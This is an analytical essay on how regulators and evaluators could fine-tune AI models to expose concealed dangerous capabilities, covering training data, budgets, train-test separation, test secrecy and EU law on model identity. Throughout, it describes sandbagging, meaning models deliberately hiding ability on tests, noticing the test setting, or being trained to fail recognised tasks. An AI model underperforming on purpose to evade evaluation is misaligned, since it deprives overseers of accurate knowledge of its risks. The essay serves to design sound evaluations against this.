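The guidelines forbid training on solutions to the test tasks but leave the choice of other training data largely to the evaluator. The evaluator can judge the data by whether they help models that have an ability much more than models that lack it. As *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out, an elicitation procedure provides no evidence if it succeeds equally often with both kinds of model.

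Suppose after a certain kind of training, 80% of models that already had the ability pass the test, and so do 4% of models that lacked it. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model had the ability by 80/4, or 20. If the training data contain the answers, both figures might be 99%, and a pass doesn't change the odds. Evaluators can estimate the 80% by training reference models they know have the ability. To estimate the 4%, they need models that lack it, which are harder to identify because failure doesn't prove inability. A much older and smaller model is probably the best substitute.

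The table ranks five kinds of data from least to most objectionable, for a test that consists of repairing web servers.

| Training data | Example | What a gain would show |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-format examples | Listing the files in a folder with a correctly written command | The model could do the tasks but not operate the tools |
| General agent trajectories | Cleaning up a spreadsheet, booking a trip | The model could do the tasks once it worked persistently and checked its results |
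| The same skill in another domain | Finding the fault in a database | The model can apply the skill broadly, whether it already had it or has just learned it |
| Other tasks from the tested family | Repairing different web servers | The model can do such tasks after practice, which may have taught it facts about them |
| Solutions to the test tasks | Repairing the same web servers | The model can remember the answers |

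Developers can hardly object to training on examples of the tool format. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SERA*, a study of cheap ways to train coding agents, that a model can't work as such an agent if it can't produce valid tool calls, whatever its other abilities. The examples should be trivial tasks, so that they teach only the format. A regulator could publish them and let developers do this part of the training before they submit a model.

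General agent trajectories may teach a model some planning without teaching it anything about the subject of the test, but they may not bring out enough of the model's ability. Song and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on two general coding datasets whose trajectories averaged only four rounds, and it solved 0.2% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 11.0% when trained on artificial repair tasks alone, and 16.6% when trained on the full mixture of 13 datasets, which included those repair tasks. Varied data therefore helped, but probably not enough to replace data on the tested skill.

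A large gain from training a model on the same skill in another domain is hard to dismiss, because agents usually transfer little from one environment to another. The absence of a gain is much weaker evidence. For example, Oak, one of the sandbagging models in the auditing game, kept hiding its ability on hacking puzzles after training on reasoning questions.

The hardest dispute is over training on other tasks from the tested family. Shen and colleagues trained a model on 8,000 trajectories set in the code of Django, a web framework that supplies 231 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. None of the trajectories drew on the bugs in the test. The model then solved 52% of the Django tasks, about as many as the much larger model that had produced the trajectories. When trained on general coding data instead, it did not match the larger model even after 16,000 trajectories. Shen and colleagues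 attribute the difference to knowledge of Django's code that the trained model had stored in its weights, so a developer could fairly say that the training taught the model. Yet training on data this close to the test is also the most reliable way to remove sandbagging. An evaluator should therefore use such data last and report the scores from before and after.

The training data should not include solutions to the test tasks. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators can exclude the affected tasks if a model seems to have memorised solutions anyway. A surprisingly high score isn't enough to justify this by itself, so evaluators need more specific evidence, such as long word-for-word quotations or a high score despite poor reasoning.

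The choice of dataset matters even among datasets of the same kind. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that the same model can get substantially different scores after fine-tuning on different reasoning datasets. A regulator should therefore choose the datasets before seeing the model and use the same ones for every developer's model. Otherwise a developer whose model does worse will object that its competitor's model was trained on different data.

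### Where the demonstrations come from

Two sets of demonstrations can cover the same tasks but differ in how much outside skill they add. Those written by human experts are the easiest to challenge in court, because they can contain years of professional knowledge. Human demonstrations may also teach little to a model that normally reasons before it acts, because they can lack explanations. Song and colleagues' data include about 1,000 recordings of people using websites, and none explains why the person took a particular action. In most of the other datasets, explanations accompany at least 90% of the tool calls.

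A model's own successful runs are much easier to defend as training data. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, had an open-weight coding model attempt 54 security puzzles written for high school students, then trained it five times over on its 33 successful runs. The trained model did consistently better than the original on 36 other puzzles. The researchers excluded outside help partly because it would be harder to tell how much the model itself contributed to the risk, which a developer and a regulator would also argue about.

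In this method, the evaluator adds little more than a pass-or-fail verdict on each run, which is at most one bit per puzzle, or 54 bits in total. The model may also learn facts about the practice environment, so those facts shouldn't include anything the test depends on. More training isn't always better. After ten passes through the data instead of five, the model's solutions were less varied and it benefited less from repeated attempts. A model that never succeeds, perhaps because it always hides its ability, first needs demonstrations from someone else.

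Demonstrations will usually come from a stronger model, because these are cheap and plentiful. They may also carry skill that the tested model lacked, but two results from Shen and colleagues suggest that this matters less when there are few demonstrations. First, they compared demonstrations from two models that scored 50.5% and 60.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The choice of model made no difference with small and moderate amounts of data, and the stronger one helped only with large amounts. Second, unverified demonstrations worked as well as verified ones. Shen and colleagues suspect that even a failed repair shows how to turn an intention into a code change. The early gains therefore seem to come mostly from learning how to work as an agent, and much less from copying better solutions.

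An evaluator could further weaken the developer's objection by choosing a demonstrator that scores below the legal threshold. If the threshold is 50% and the demonstrator scores 40%, a tested model can't reach 60% just by copying. A result of 51% would be less convincing, because trained models sometimes slightly outperform their demonstrators, as the Django model did. A model that stays below the threshold might still be able to exceed it, because Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on weak demonstrations can leave much of a hidden ability undetected.

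### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, the evaluator supplies only tasks and a grader, so the argument over demonstrations doesn't arise and the ranking of training data applies to the tasks. Test tasks must be excluded from training even without their solutions, because the model can find the answers by trial and error, and training will make it repeat them. A limit on the number of tasks also restricts training much less than a limit on demonstrations would, because the model can attempt each task thousands of times.

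Shen and colleagues note that reward-based training can keep improving a strong model beyond the level of any available demonstrator. A long run might therefore give the model abilities that no outsider could have produced, so this kind of training needs a firm limit on computing power.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious published attempt, which produced little improvement. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, the team tried to make the model as capable as possible at hacking and at biology related to weapons. For hacking, they used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods to train it on 264 security puzzles of high school, university or unclassified difficulty, and kept professional puzzles for the test. Its score on the professional puzzles rose only slightly, within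 the margin of error. Demonstrations from a stronger OpenAI model didn't help either, even after gpt-oss had reworded them in its own style. Wallace and colleagues find this unsurprising because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent.

The remaining failures are hard to classify as spurious or real under METR's guidelines. They included badly formatted tool calls, misjudged time limits and giving up too soon. Several of these would count as spurious on METR's lists, so an evaluator following the guidelines would have fixed them, rerun the tasks and probably reported a higher score. But a small amount of training is supposed to fix a spurious failure, and these remained after a large amount. Perhaps the training wasn't aimed at them, or perhaps they were closer to real failures than they looked.

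### Limits on the amount of training

A cap on the number of examples is easy to check but hard to define. Wei and colleagues split their 33 successful runs into 181 single steps before training, so the same data could count as 33 examples or 181. A cap on computing power is more precise, and the evaluator can prove compliance with its logs. But it doesn't keep out information, because training on one demonstration that contains a crucial fact takes almost no computing power. A cap on staff hours limits how much ingenuity goes into the procedure, but an hour of a leading researcher's time is worth far more than an hour of a beginner's. A cap on spending covers all of these at once, but what a given sum buys changes from year to year.

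A law on reachable capability would probably work best with a cap on both money and staff hours and a separate list of permitted data. Evaluators would still report the computing power and number of examples they used, so that another team could repeat the work.

The amounts of data and training should be based on the resources of the people the law is worried about. The EU code's duty to match misuse actors follows this principle but doesn't set an amount of training. Companies' own policies can be just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 75% for linking its elicitation effort to the resources of likely attackers, but notes that the developer didn't specify those resources or the computing power for fine-tuning.

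In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Evaluators would fix these attributes before testing, as medical researchers file an analysis plan before a trial. This would suit a legal test well because neither side could adjust the budget after seeing the score.

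Zhang's scheme covers deliberate misuse, so it can't set the training budget for finding ability that a model conceals on its own initiative. Evaluators could use reference models to set that budget. It should be large enough to recover the hidden ability of password-locked models, but small enough that models without the ability stay below the threshold. If no budget meets both conditions, the procedure can't separate the two groups, and the regulator needs a different procedure.

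Small budgets can achieve a lot. Wei and colleagues gave each of five methods eight hours on one H100 chip, costing less than $36. The best method raised the agent's success rate by more than 40% relative to a baseline of 58%. It rewrote the prompt after each failed attempt and involved no training. It also had many tries at each puzzle, while the baseline had one. Another method, training on the model's own successes, took 7.1 of the eight hours. The 40% improvement is therefore weak evidence about fine-tuning alone, but it shows that a cap on training should be part of a wider budget that includes prompts and repeated attempts.

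At the other extreme, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with excellent infrastructure and a seven-figure budget for computing power. Their experiment produced a much smaller gain, but they started from a better-trained agent and tested it on harder puzzles, so the result doesn't mean that spending more achieves less.

### An example budget

Suppose a legislature is mainly worried about small software companies that turn open-weight models into agents. It decides that such a company could spare two engineers for four weeks and spend $10,000 on everything else. This is close to the effort that METR had in mind for its guidelines, which it hoped an experienced small team could follow within a month. With invented but plausible prices, the evaluator's budget might be:

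| Item | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' time | 320 hours | $100 an hour | $32,000 |
| Demonstrations from another model | 2,000 | $2 each | $4,000 |
| Training | 1,000 chip-hours | $3 an hour | $3,000 |
| Trial runs on development tasks | 1,000 chip-hours | $3 an hour | $3,000 |
| Total | | | $42,000 |

The engineers account for about three quarters of the cost, so a cap on computing power alone would miss most of the effort.

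The same budget also allows many more training runs with a small model. If each demonstration has 20,000 tokens and the model trains on all of them three times, it processes 120 million tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this takes about 16 hours on one H100 chip at typical efficiency, so the evaluator can do about 60 training runs and keep the best settings. For a model that uses a trillion parameters for every token, one run takes about 500 hours, so the evaluator can do only two. Using the same budget for every model is fair under a law on reachable capability, because the software company would have the same difficulty with large models, but it would be a mistake under a law on concealed capability, because the largest models would get the least thorough search.

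Falling costs would soon make a fixed cap out of date. Shen and colleagues estimate that their method matches the performance of SWE-smith, a method published in 2025, at one fifty-seventh of the cost. Few improvements will be that large, but suppose that everything except the engineers' time gets ten times cheaper each year. Work that cost $1 million in 2027 would then cost $10,000 in 2029, which the company in the example could afford.

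How outdated a cap becomes depends on its wording. If the regulations prescribe 2,000 demonstrations from a particular dataset, the test will stay at its 2027 level while outsiders' training methods improve. The test will instead get stricter as training gets cheaper if the regulations prescribe $10,000, 320 staff hours and the best methods available at the time of the test. A model could then pass in 2027 and fail in 2029 without any change to its weights. Its developer would be annoyed, but the result would be correct because other people could do more with the model by then.

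If a model's weights are open, testing it again after release is too late. To protect against what the same company could do two years after release, the evaluator would have to spend about $1 million in 2027 instead of $10,000. The $1 million is within the range that Wallace and colleagues assumed for someone attacking gpt-oss.

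## Separation of training tasks from test tasks

A cap on spending doesn't stop evaluators from training a model on near-copies of the test tasks. So a regulation must also set the held-out separation, which is how much the test tasks must differ from everything the model trained on.

### Five levels of separation

Suppose evaluators train a model to use the command line to clear a full disk on a Linux web server. The table lists five ways a test task could be new to that model, starting with the smallest change. A template here is a task with blanks that the designer can fill in many ways, and a task family is a group of templates for the same kind of job.

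| What is new | Example of a test task | What the model can no longer rely on remembering |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Clear a full disk on a server with a different name and different files | Names, addresses and passwords |
| Template | Renew a web server's expired security certificate | A fixed series of commands |
| Task family | Move a customer database to a new machine | The usual faults of web servers and their repairs |
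| Software environment | Repair a web server through a cloud company's control panel in a browser | Linux commands and the replies they produce |
| Skill | Find a supplier, agree on a price by email and pay | Almost anything except general habits, such as checking results |

A test can change the environment while keeping the same task family, for example by asking a model to repair a server through a browser when it trained on server repair in other software. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, distinguishes generalising to a new environment from generalising to a new domain. It also criticises researchers for claiming generalisation at different levels without specifying which one they mean. Regulators could easily make the same mistake by requiring only that test tasks be "new".

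Many agent tests have had too little separation between training and test tasks. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argues that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more its test tasks should differ from its training tasks. Of the 17 agent benchmarks it examined, seven had no held-out tasks and no stated plan to add any. It cites STeP, which then led the web-browsing benchmark WebArena with a score of 35.8%. STeP's developers had written rules for WebArena's own tasks. To find a user's profile on a copy of Reddit, for instance, the agent added a fixed ending to the web address, a method that would fail as soon as the site changed its addresses.

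Even an official held-out set can be very close to the training tasks. ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, uses the same six types of task in training and in its usual test. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on this test from 29.9% to 94.1%. But the model reached 83.6% without fine-tuning when its prompt included records of similar tasks, so most of the gain was available to a model that could look up a near match. The researchers also ran a harder test by keeping whole groups of tasks out of training, so that a model might learn to clean objects and then have to heat one.

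AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, also changes the software between training and test. Its 750 tasks include a challenge set that uses Amazon and Gmail. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025) explains that these apps do not appear in the training, development or normal test tasks. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 86.9% on the normal test and 67.6% on the challenge set. The 19-point gap may be due to the unfamiliar apps, but the challenge tasks may also simply be harder. GPT-4o had a gap of the same size in AppWorld's original tests, scoring about 49% on the normal tasks and 30% on the challenge set. An evaluator therefore needs scores on both sets from before training to tell how much skill carried over.

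### The close-or-distant dilemma

In his Redwood Research post on elicitation, Josh Clymer explains why neither close nor distant training tasks are safe. If the tasks are close to the test, the model may learn the tested skill during training. Clymer's example is a test of whether a model can misbehave only when it sees the date 2024. He thinks even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn this through training, so success afterward would be little evidence of what the model could do before.

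Evaluators can reduce the overlap between training and test tasks, but then the model might sandbag only on the test tasks, leaving no sandbagging for training to correct. That probably happened with Oak in the auditing game. Training on tasks unlike those in the test can also lower scores on other tasks, by an average of 3.2 points for the agent that Xi and colleagues trained on the grid.

Designers of tests for agents that learn from experience face the same dilemma. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with it by breaking a company's procedures into small rules, such as how it ranks sponsors or which companies it excludes. These rules are spread over five training tasks and combined differently in five test tasks. The agents wrote down what they learned instead of changing their weights, and their scores rose by up to 16.4 points. In a smaller experiment, agents took notes from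 worked answers in one area of business and used them in another. Their scores fell in five of the six comparisons, by up to 5 points.

The rules in *GDPevo* are private conventions that no model could have known, so a gain is good evidence of learning. An evaluator looking for concealed ability instead needs a test that doesn't depend on any fact the model could have learned only in training. Zhou and colleagues keep a chart of which rules each task uses. An evaluator could make a similar chart of facts and procedures, and remove any training task that reveals something the test requires. This would remove tasks that reveal the four-digit code from the earlier example, but probably not those that teach something vaguer, such as how to plan a repair.

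Training and test can differ even when the tasks are identical. A model trained on demonstrations predicts the next step in someone else's work, but during the test it continues its own work. Clymer, who credits the point to the researcher Fabien Roger, warns that a model able to notice this difference could imitate the demonstrations faithfully and still sandbag on the test. Evaluators could make the difference harder to notice by inserting human-written steps at irregular points in the model's own attempts. Reinforcement learning would remove the difference, but a sandbagging model might then avoid trying strategies that succeed.

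### Why a random split is not enough

Researchers usually split tasks into training and test sets at random. With thousands of tasks, this works well against selective sandbagging, because any common kind of task will almost certainly appear in both sets. But an autonomy test may have only a few dozen tasks, since each can take days to build. Clymer imagines ten dangerous tasks split into two groups of five, with the only task about collusion (secretly cooperating with another AI) in the test group. If the model fails that task, the evaluator can't conclude that it is unable to collude, because it may be sandbagging on that task alone.

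The problem persists with somewhat more tasks. Suppose a model hides its ability on three of 30 tasks, and the evaluator randomly assigns 15 to training and 15 to the test. There is about an 11% chance that all three land in the test, so the model isn't trained on them directly. There is an equal chance that all three land in training, in which case the final score doesn't measure the model's ability on them.

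Random splitting can also put near-copies of a task in both the training and test sets. According to *TabAgent* (2026), AppWorld has 750 tasks, three for each of 250 scenarios. A random half-and-half split would leave about three quarters of the test tasks sharing a scenario with at least one training task.

It is better to deliberately assign whole families of tasks to either training or testing. Clymer advises asking whether a model that sandbags on the test would also be likely to sandbag in training. That is the right question, but a court would struggle to review an evaluator's guess about a model's motives. Reporting separate scores for test tasks that closely resemble the training tasks and those that don't would make the result depend less on that guess.

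### A worked example with two scores

Suppose an autonomy test has 20 task families. The evaluators train a model on ten of them, holding back some instances for the test, and leave the other ten untouched. Before training, the model scores 30% on both the held-back instances and the untouched families.

| Test tasks | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instances of trained families | 30% | 62% | 32 points |
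| Untouched families | 30% | 41% | 11 points |

The model improved by 11 points on task families it had never practised, so this is the general gain. If the trained families benefited from the same general gain, the other 21 of their 32 points are specific to those families.

That assumption could be wrong, since the untouched families might be harder to improve on even though both groups started at 30%. The evaluators can check by training a second copy of the supplied model on the other ten families and testing it in the same way, so that each family is trained on in one run and left untouched in the other. This doubles the amount of training, but it is much more convincing than an argument over whether the two groups were equally difficult.

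For a law on reachable capability, 62% is the right figure if outsiders know what job they want done and can train the agent for it. For example, a criminal who wants an agent to break into hospital computers will train it on break-ins. The figure would be too high if only the evaluators could obtain good practice tasks. For a company that sells a general agent to customers whose tasks it can't predict, 41% is a better estimate.

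A law on concealed capability should normally start from 41% as well. The extra 11 points can't come from remembering facts about the tested families, although training might have taught the model a general skill such as keeping notes. The other 21 points could reflect new knowledge or existing ability that only close training brought out. If the supplied model occasionally completed the same tasks in repeated attempts, the evaluator would have a reason to count some of those 21 points too. With a threshold of 50%, the choice between 41% and 62% determines whether the model exceeds it.

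With 50 tasks in each group, the standard error of the general gain is about 10 points, so an 11-point gain could easily be luck. With 400 tasks in each group, it would be about 3 points. These figures assume that results are independent, but tasks from the same family tend to succeed or fail together, so the evaluators also need many families.

### Giving every model the same training

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish training on test data, meaning the questions themselves, from training on the test task, meaning questions of the same kind. They regard the first as cheating and the second as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Because developers train on the test task to different degrees, the researchers propose making comparisons fairer by giving every model the same task training before comparing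 scores.

One study compared 56 models on two tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). For the same amount of pre-training computation, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already received similar practice.

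Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the advantage deliberately by fine-tuning some of the older models on the same data, which put those models about 9 points ahead on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When they gave all the models further task training, the difference almost disappeared. This is good evidence that giving models the same training can cancel out differences in their earlier preparation.

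Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, then compared the resulting rankings. Agreement between benchmarks rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. The average Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks ranked a given pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time, up from 76%.

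Equal training is attractive for a legal test because it counters two opposite incentives. A developer gains by preparing its model for the test if it wants a place on a leaderboard, but by leaving the model unprepared if it wants to avoid a licence. If every model gets enough of the same practice, neither choice should affect the score much.

A regulator still can't tell from a fair ranking whether a model is above 50%. Zhang and colleagues note that minor changes in the test data often change absolute scores, while rankings tend to be more stable. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, one small model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the training dataset. A model that scored 45% with one dataset and 61% with another would need a licence only if the regulator had chosen the second.

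That study found a more stable method. The model first trains on a single question with its answer, then practises on the test questions without their answers, and the training rewards whichever answer most of its attempts agree on. The choice of first question changed the score by less than 1 point. Models that practised on half of the test did almost equally well on the other half. But this method would be hard to use for an autonomy test, because attempts to repair a server don't produce a short answer to vote on. The vote would also reward a sandbagging model that gave the same wrong answer every time.

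The experiments on equal training differ from autonomy tests in other ways. Zhang and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice questions and no model above 14 billion parameters. They also excluded six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, for example when more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. Such exclusions are reasonable in a study of rankings, but an evaluator can't drop the tasks on which a developer's model fails to improve.

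Equal training before the test suits a legal threshold better if the law defines that threshold by a reference model. A regulator could then ask whether a new model does at least as well as a chosen older model after the same training. Someone would still have to decide which older model marks the point where restrictions should begin. Evaluators should also report scores from before this training, since Zhang and colleagues recommend equal training in addition to ordinary testing.

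### Protecting the test tasks

Leaked test tasks usually raise a model's score. Under a legal threshold they could also lower it, because a developer who has seen the tasks could train its model to recognise and fail them. A separate party should therefore hold the test tasks, and neither the developer nor the fine-tuning team should see them before the final test. The fine-tuning team's development tasks should preferably come from different task families than the test tasks.

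The European Commission's text of the EU code says that developers can help show an evaluation's internal validity by preventing the use of test data in training, "using train-test splits and respecting canary strings". It doesn't specify how different the training and test tasks must be, so evaluators who only renamed the servers between the two would still have a train-test split.

A canary string is a long, unique series of characters that a test's designers put in every file. Developers can search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably seen some of those files. The string protects against accidental training on the test, but not against a developer who deletes the string and keeps the tasks.

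Evaluators can also search for overlap directly. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents take improper shortcuts, describes three ways information about a test can reach a model. Material from one source can end up in both the training and test sets, training examples can be near-duplicates of test items, or researchers can check the same test set repeatedly. It also notes that searching for matching text misses paraphrases.

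*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, almost 5 million possible pairs, for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. It compared the full instructions but not the answers or the private scoring criteria. This keeps the answers out of the process, but it could miss two tasks with different descriptions and the same solution, such as two broken websites with the same faulty setting. For a legal test, the party holding the test tasks should also compare the solutions.

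Repeated testing on the same tasks can inflate a model's score even if a search finds no overlap between the training and test tasks. Suppose a model's true score is 45%, and the evaluators try 20 versions of their procedure on the same 100 test tasks. If the versions are equally good and their results vary independently, the best will score about 54% by luck alone, enough to pass a 50% threshold. The custodian should therefore allow one scored run of a procedure that the evaluators have fixed in advance, and permit reruns only for documented technical faults.

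A test task may stop being secret once a closed model has attempted it, because the instructions pass through the developer's servers. Developers who sign the EU code may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission. An evaluator would find it hard to verify compliance, so it is safer to run the model on machines the evaluator controls. If that isn't possible, the custodian should retire the tasks after one use.

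Replacing retired tasks is getting easier. Zhou and colleagues' automated system produced 120 new tasks in under two days. But new tasks might be easier or harder than the old ones, and a developer could reasonably object if its model failed because the new tasks were harder. The custodian can check for a difference in difficulty by running the same reference models on both sets. An automated system also has to stay secret, because a developer who obtained it could generate as many practice tasks as it wanted.

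## Whether the fine-tuned model is the model the law regulates

Suppose the evaluators use fair training data, stay within their budget and keep the test tasks secret, and a model crosses the threshold only after fine-tuning. The developer can still object that the evaluators tested the wrong model. On this view, the law applies to the model the developer supplied, and fine-tuning produces a different model because it changes the weights. A score for one model is no evidence about another, so the fine-tuned model's score can't determine how the law treats the supplied model.

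This argument combines the legal question of which versions of a model a developer is responsible for with the scientific question of how much a test of one version reveals about another.

### The steps of the objection

The law applies to the supplied model, but that leaves open which facts about the model matter. US law requires sellers of agricultural seed to print the germination rate on the label. A laboratory measures this rate by planting a sample under standard conditions and counting the seedlings. The rate is a fact about the seeds, even though the laboratory counts seedlings. Similarly, a law on reachable capability regulates the supplied model according to what people can turn it into. If a law covers only what the model does as supplied, the objection that the test measured a different model is correct.

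Strictly speaking, new weights make a different model, but few developers would want a court to apply this rule consistently. Companies often retrain models after release. If every change made a new model, a developer that passed the autonomy test in March and trained the model to be more polite in April would be selling an untested model. It is also less clear that low-rank adaptation makes a different model, because it leaves the supplied weights unchanged.

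A fine-tuned model's score can be evidence about the model as supplied, because training can bring out abilities the model already had. But the demonstrations used in training may also teach the model how to do the test tasks. The score is therefore evidence about the supplied model only to the extent that evaluators can work out what the training contributed.

### When EU law treats a modified model as new

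The EU's AI Act states that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but doesn't specify when this happens. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), that depends on who makes the change.

If the original developer, or someone acting on its behalf, fine-tunes a model, it is still the same model. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers work in overlapping steps, such as merging the weights of several versions, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

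A company that modifies another company's model may become the "provider" of the modified model, the Act's term for whoever is legally responsible for it. This happens if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indication is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for an original model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for one that doesn't.

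An evaluator's fine-tuning would normally use far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Suppose a model with 32 billion parameters was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens. For a given model, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so fine-tuning would have to process 12 trillion tokens to reach a third. That is 100,000 times the 120 million tokens processed by a training run in the earlier example budget. The Commission acknowledges that few current modifications may meet the criterion.

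Even a much larger fine-tuning run wouldn't turn the evaluators into providers if they only tested their copy, because under the Act a provider has to place a model on the market under its own name or trademark.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and clarifications of the Act's scope. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the definitions of "provider" and "substantial modification". The second definition concerns complete AI systems and depends partly on whether the provider foresaw the change. The one-third criterion comes from the guidelines, which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

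The EU code of practice also says that one model may have many versions, including versions fine-tuned for different purposes. When developers assess risk, "model" means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. It means a single version when developers compare different models.

Developers who sign the code must normally let some outside evaluators use the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, even if it isn't for sale. They must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when fully elicited. A developer could therefore hardly object under the code that a test used a version customers can't buy.

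### Why legal identity doesn't settle the evidence

Suppose the developer and an unconnected company each train the same supplied model on the same data, using half as much computing power as the original training, and get identical weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer's result is a later stage of the original model, while the other company's result is probably a new model if the company sells it. Both would get the same score on an autonomy test, and that score would be equally strong evidence about the supplied model. It is sensible for a law to decide who has to document the model and manage its risks, as this rule does, but the rule can't determine what a test proves.

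Two versions of a model can count as the same model and have very different abilities. In METR's study, OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised its score from 5% to 30%. Both versions would belong to one lifecycle under the guidelines, but it would be a mistake to use 30% as the score of the raw model as supplied. Conversely, a company could train a model on medical images using more than a third of the original computing power, which would make it a new model, without making it any better at running servers or changing its autonomy score.

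The one-third criterion therefore helps a regulator argue against the claim that a small fine-tuning run creates a new model in law. But it doesn't show that the supplied model already had the ability, because even a tiny run can teach a model the four-digit code in the earlier example.

### Training a reference model as a control

Evaluators can estimate what the training contributed by giving the same training to a reference model, a second model whose ability they already know. For this experiment, it should be a model that lacks the tested ability. (The code's "safe reference model" is something else, a model that serves as a benchmark for acceptable risk.)

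The evaluators train the reference model and the candidate (the model under test) on the same demonstrations with the same method, then compare the gains. Suppose the candidate's score rises from 25% to 55%. The table shows two possible results for the reference.

| Model | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 25% | 55% | 30 points |
| Reference that gains a lot | 10% | 38% | 28 points |
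| Reference that gains little | 10% | 14% | 4 points |

If the reference model rises to 38%, the training did almost as much for a model without the ability as it did for the candidate, so the candidate's gain is poor evidence that it already had the ability. The evaluators should check whether the demonstrations reveal facts needed for the test. The candidate might still have been hiding some ability, but this experiment wouldn't show it. Under a law that covers reachable capability, the candidate's 55% could still count if outsiders could obtain similar demonstrations.

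If the reference rises only to 14%, the demonstrations did little for a model without the ability, so something about the candidate probably explains most of the difference. The candidate may already have been able to do the tasks, or its earlier training may have covered enough about computers for it to learn them quickly. Under a law on concealed capability, only the first explanation counts against the developer.

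The evaluators also need enough test tasks. With 100 tasks and independent results, the standard error of the difference between the two gains is about 8 or 9 points. The 26-point difference is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but chance could plausibly explain a 10-point difference.

### Why a weaker reference can mislead

The comparison assumes that if the candidate had lacked the ability, as the reference did, it would have gained about as much. This is doubtful if the reference is a much weaker model, which may learn more slowly from the same demonstrations, or learn the right commands but lose track of them during a long task. The reference's small gain would then make the candidate's gain look more like existing ability than it was.

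Compounding errors add to the problem. Suppose each task has 20 independent steps and a model fails if it gets any step wrong. The candidate's rise from 25% to 55% then means that its error rate per step fell from 6.7% to 2.9%, a reduction of 56%. The same reduction would raise a reference from 10% to 38%, but it would raise the weakest reference from 1% to only about 15%, a gain of 14 points compared with the candidate's 30.

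A reference model with the same starting score may still learn at a different speed. *No Second Run* (2026) measures learning speed by fine-tuning models on different amounts of the same data and recording how many points each gains for every tenfold increase. It reports that a model with a lower initial score can eventually overtake one that started higher. Two honest models that both start at 25% could therefore gain very different amounts.

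The error can also favour the developer. Models that are already good agents tend to gain less from further training, so such a candidate could gain less than the reference even if it was hiding some ability.

A reference model can mislead evaluators who compare only the scores from before training. In the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues describe, the blue team's trusted reference, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 97% at tic-tac-toe, far above Baobab and Maple. The comparison made these two larger, honest models appear to be sandbagging.

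Yew, the honest model, was identical to the reference except for its padded layers. The blue team still put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95%. Training Yew and the reference in the same way would probably have produced similar gains, which would have been good evidence that Yew wasn't hiding anything.

Evaluators could correct for learning speed by also teaching both models an invented command language that neither could have seen. Suppose the candidate gains 24 points on tasks in that language and the reference gains 8, so the candidate learns about three times as fast. If the reference gains 4 points on the real test, a candidate without the ability might gain about 12. The candidate gained 30, so the other 18 points would need another explanation. This estimate is rough, since a model may learn one skill quickly and another slowly.

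They could also give the reference model more demonstrations. If it gains 30 points after ten times as much training data, the demonstrations can teach the skill, and the candidate may simply have learned it faster. If it stays at 14%, the result is harder to interpret, because the reference model may be too weak to learn the skill.

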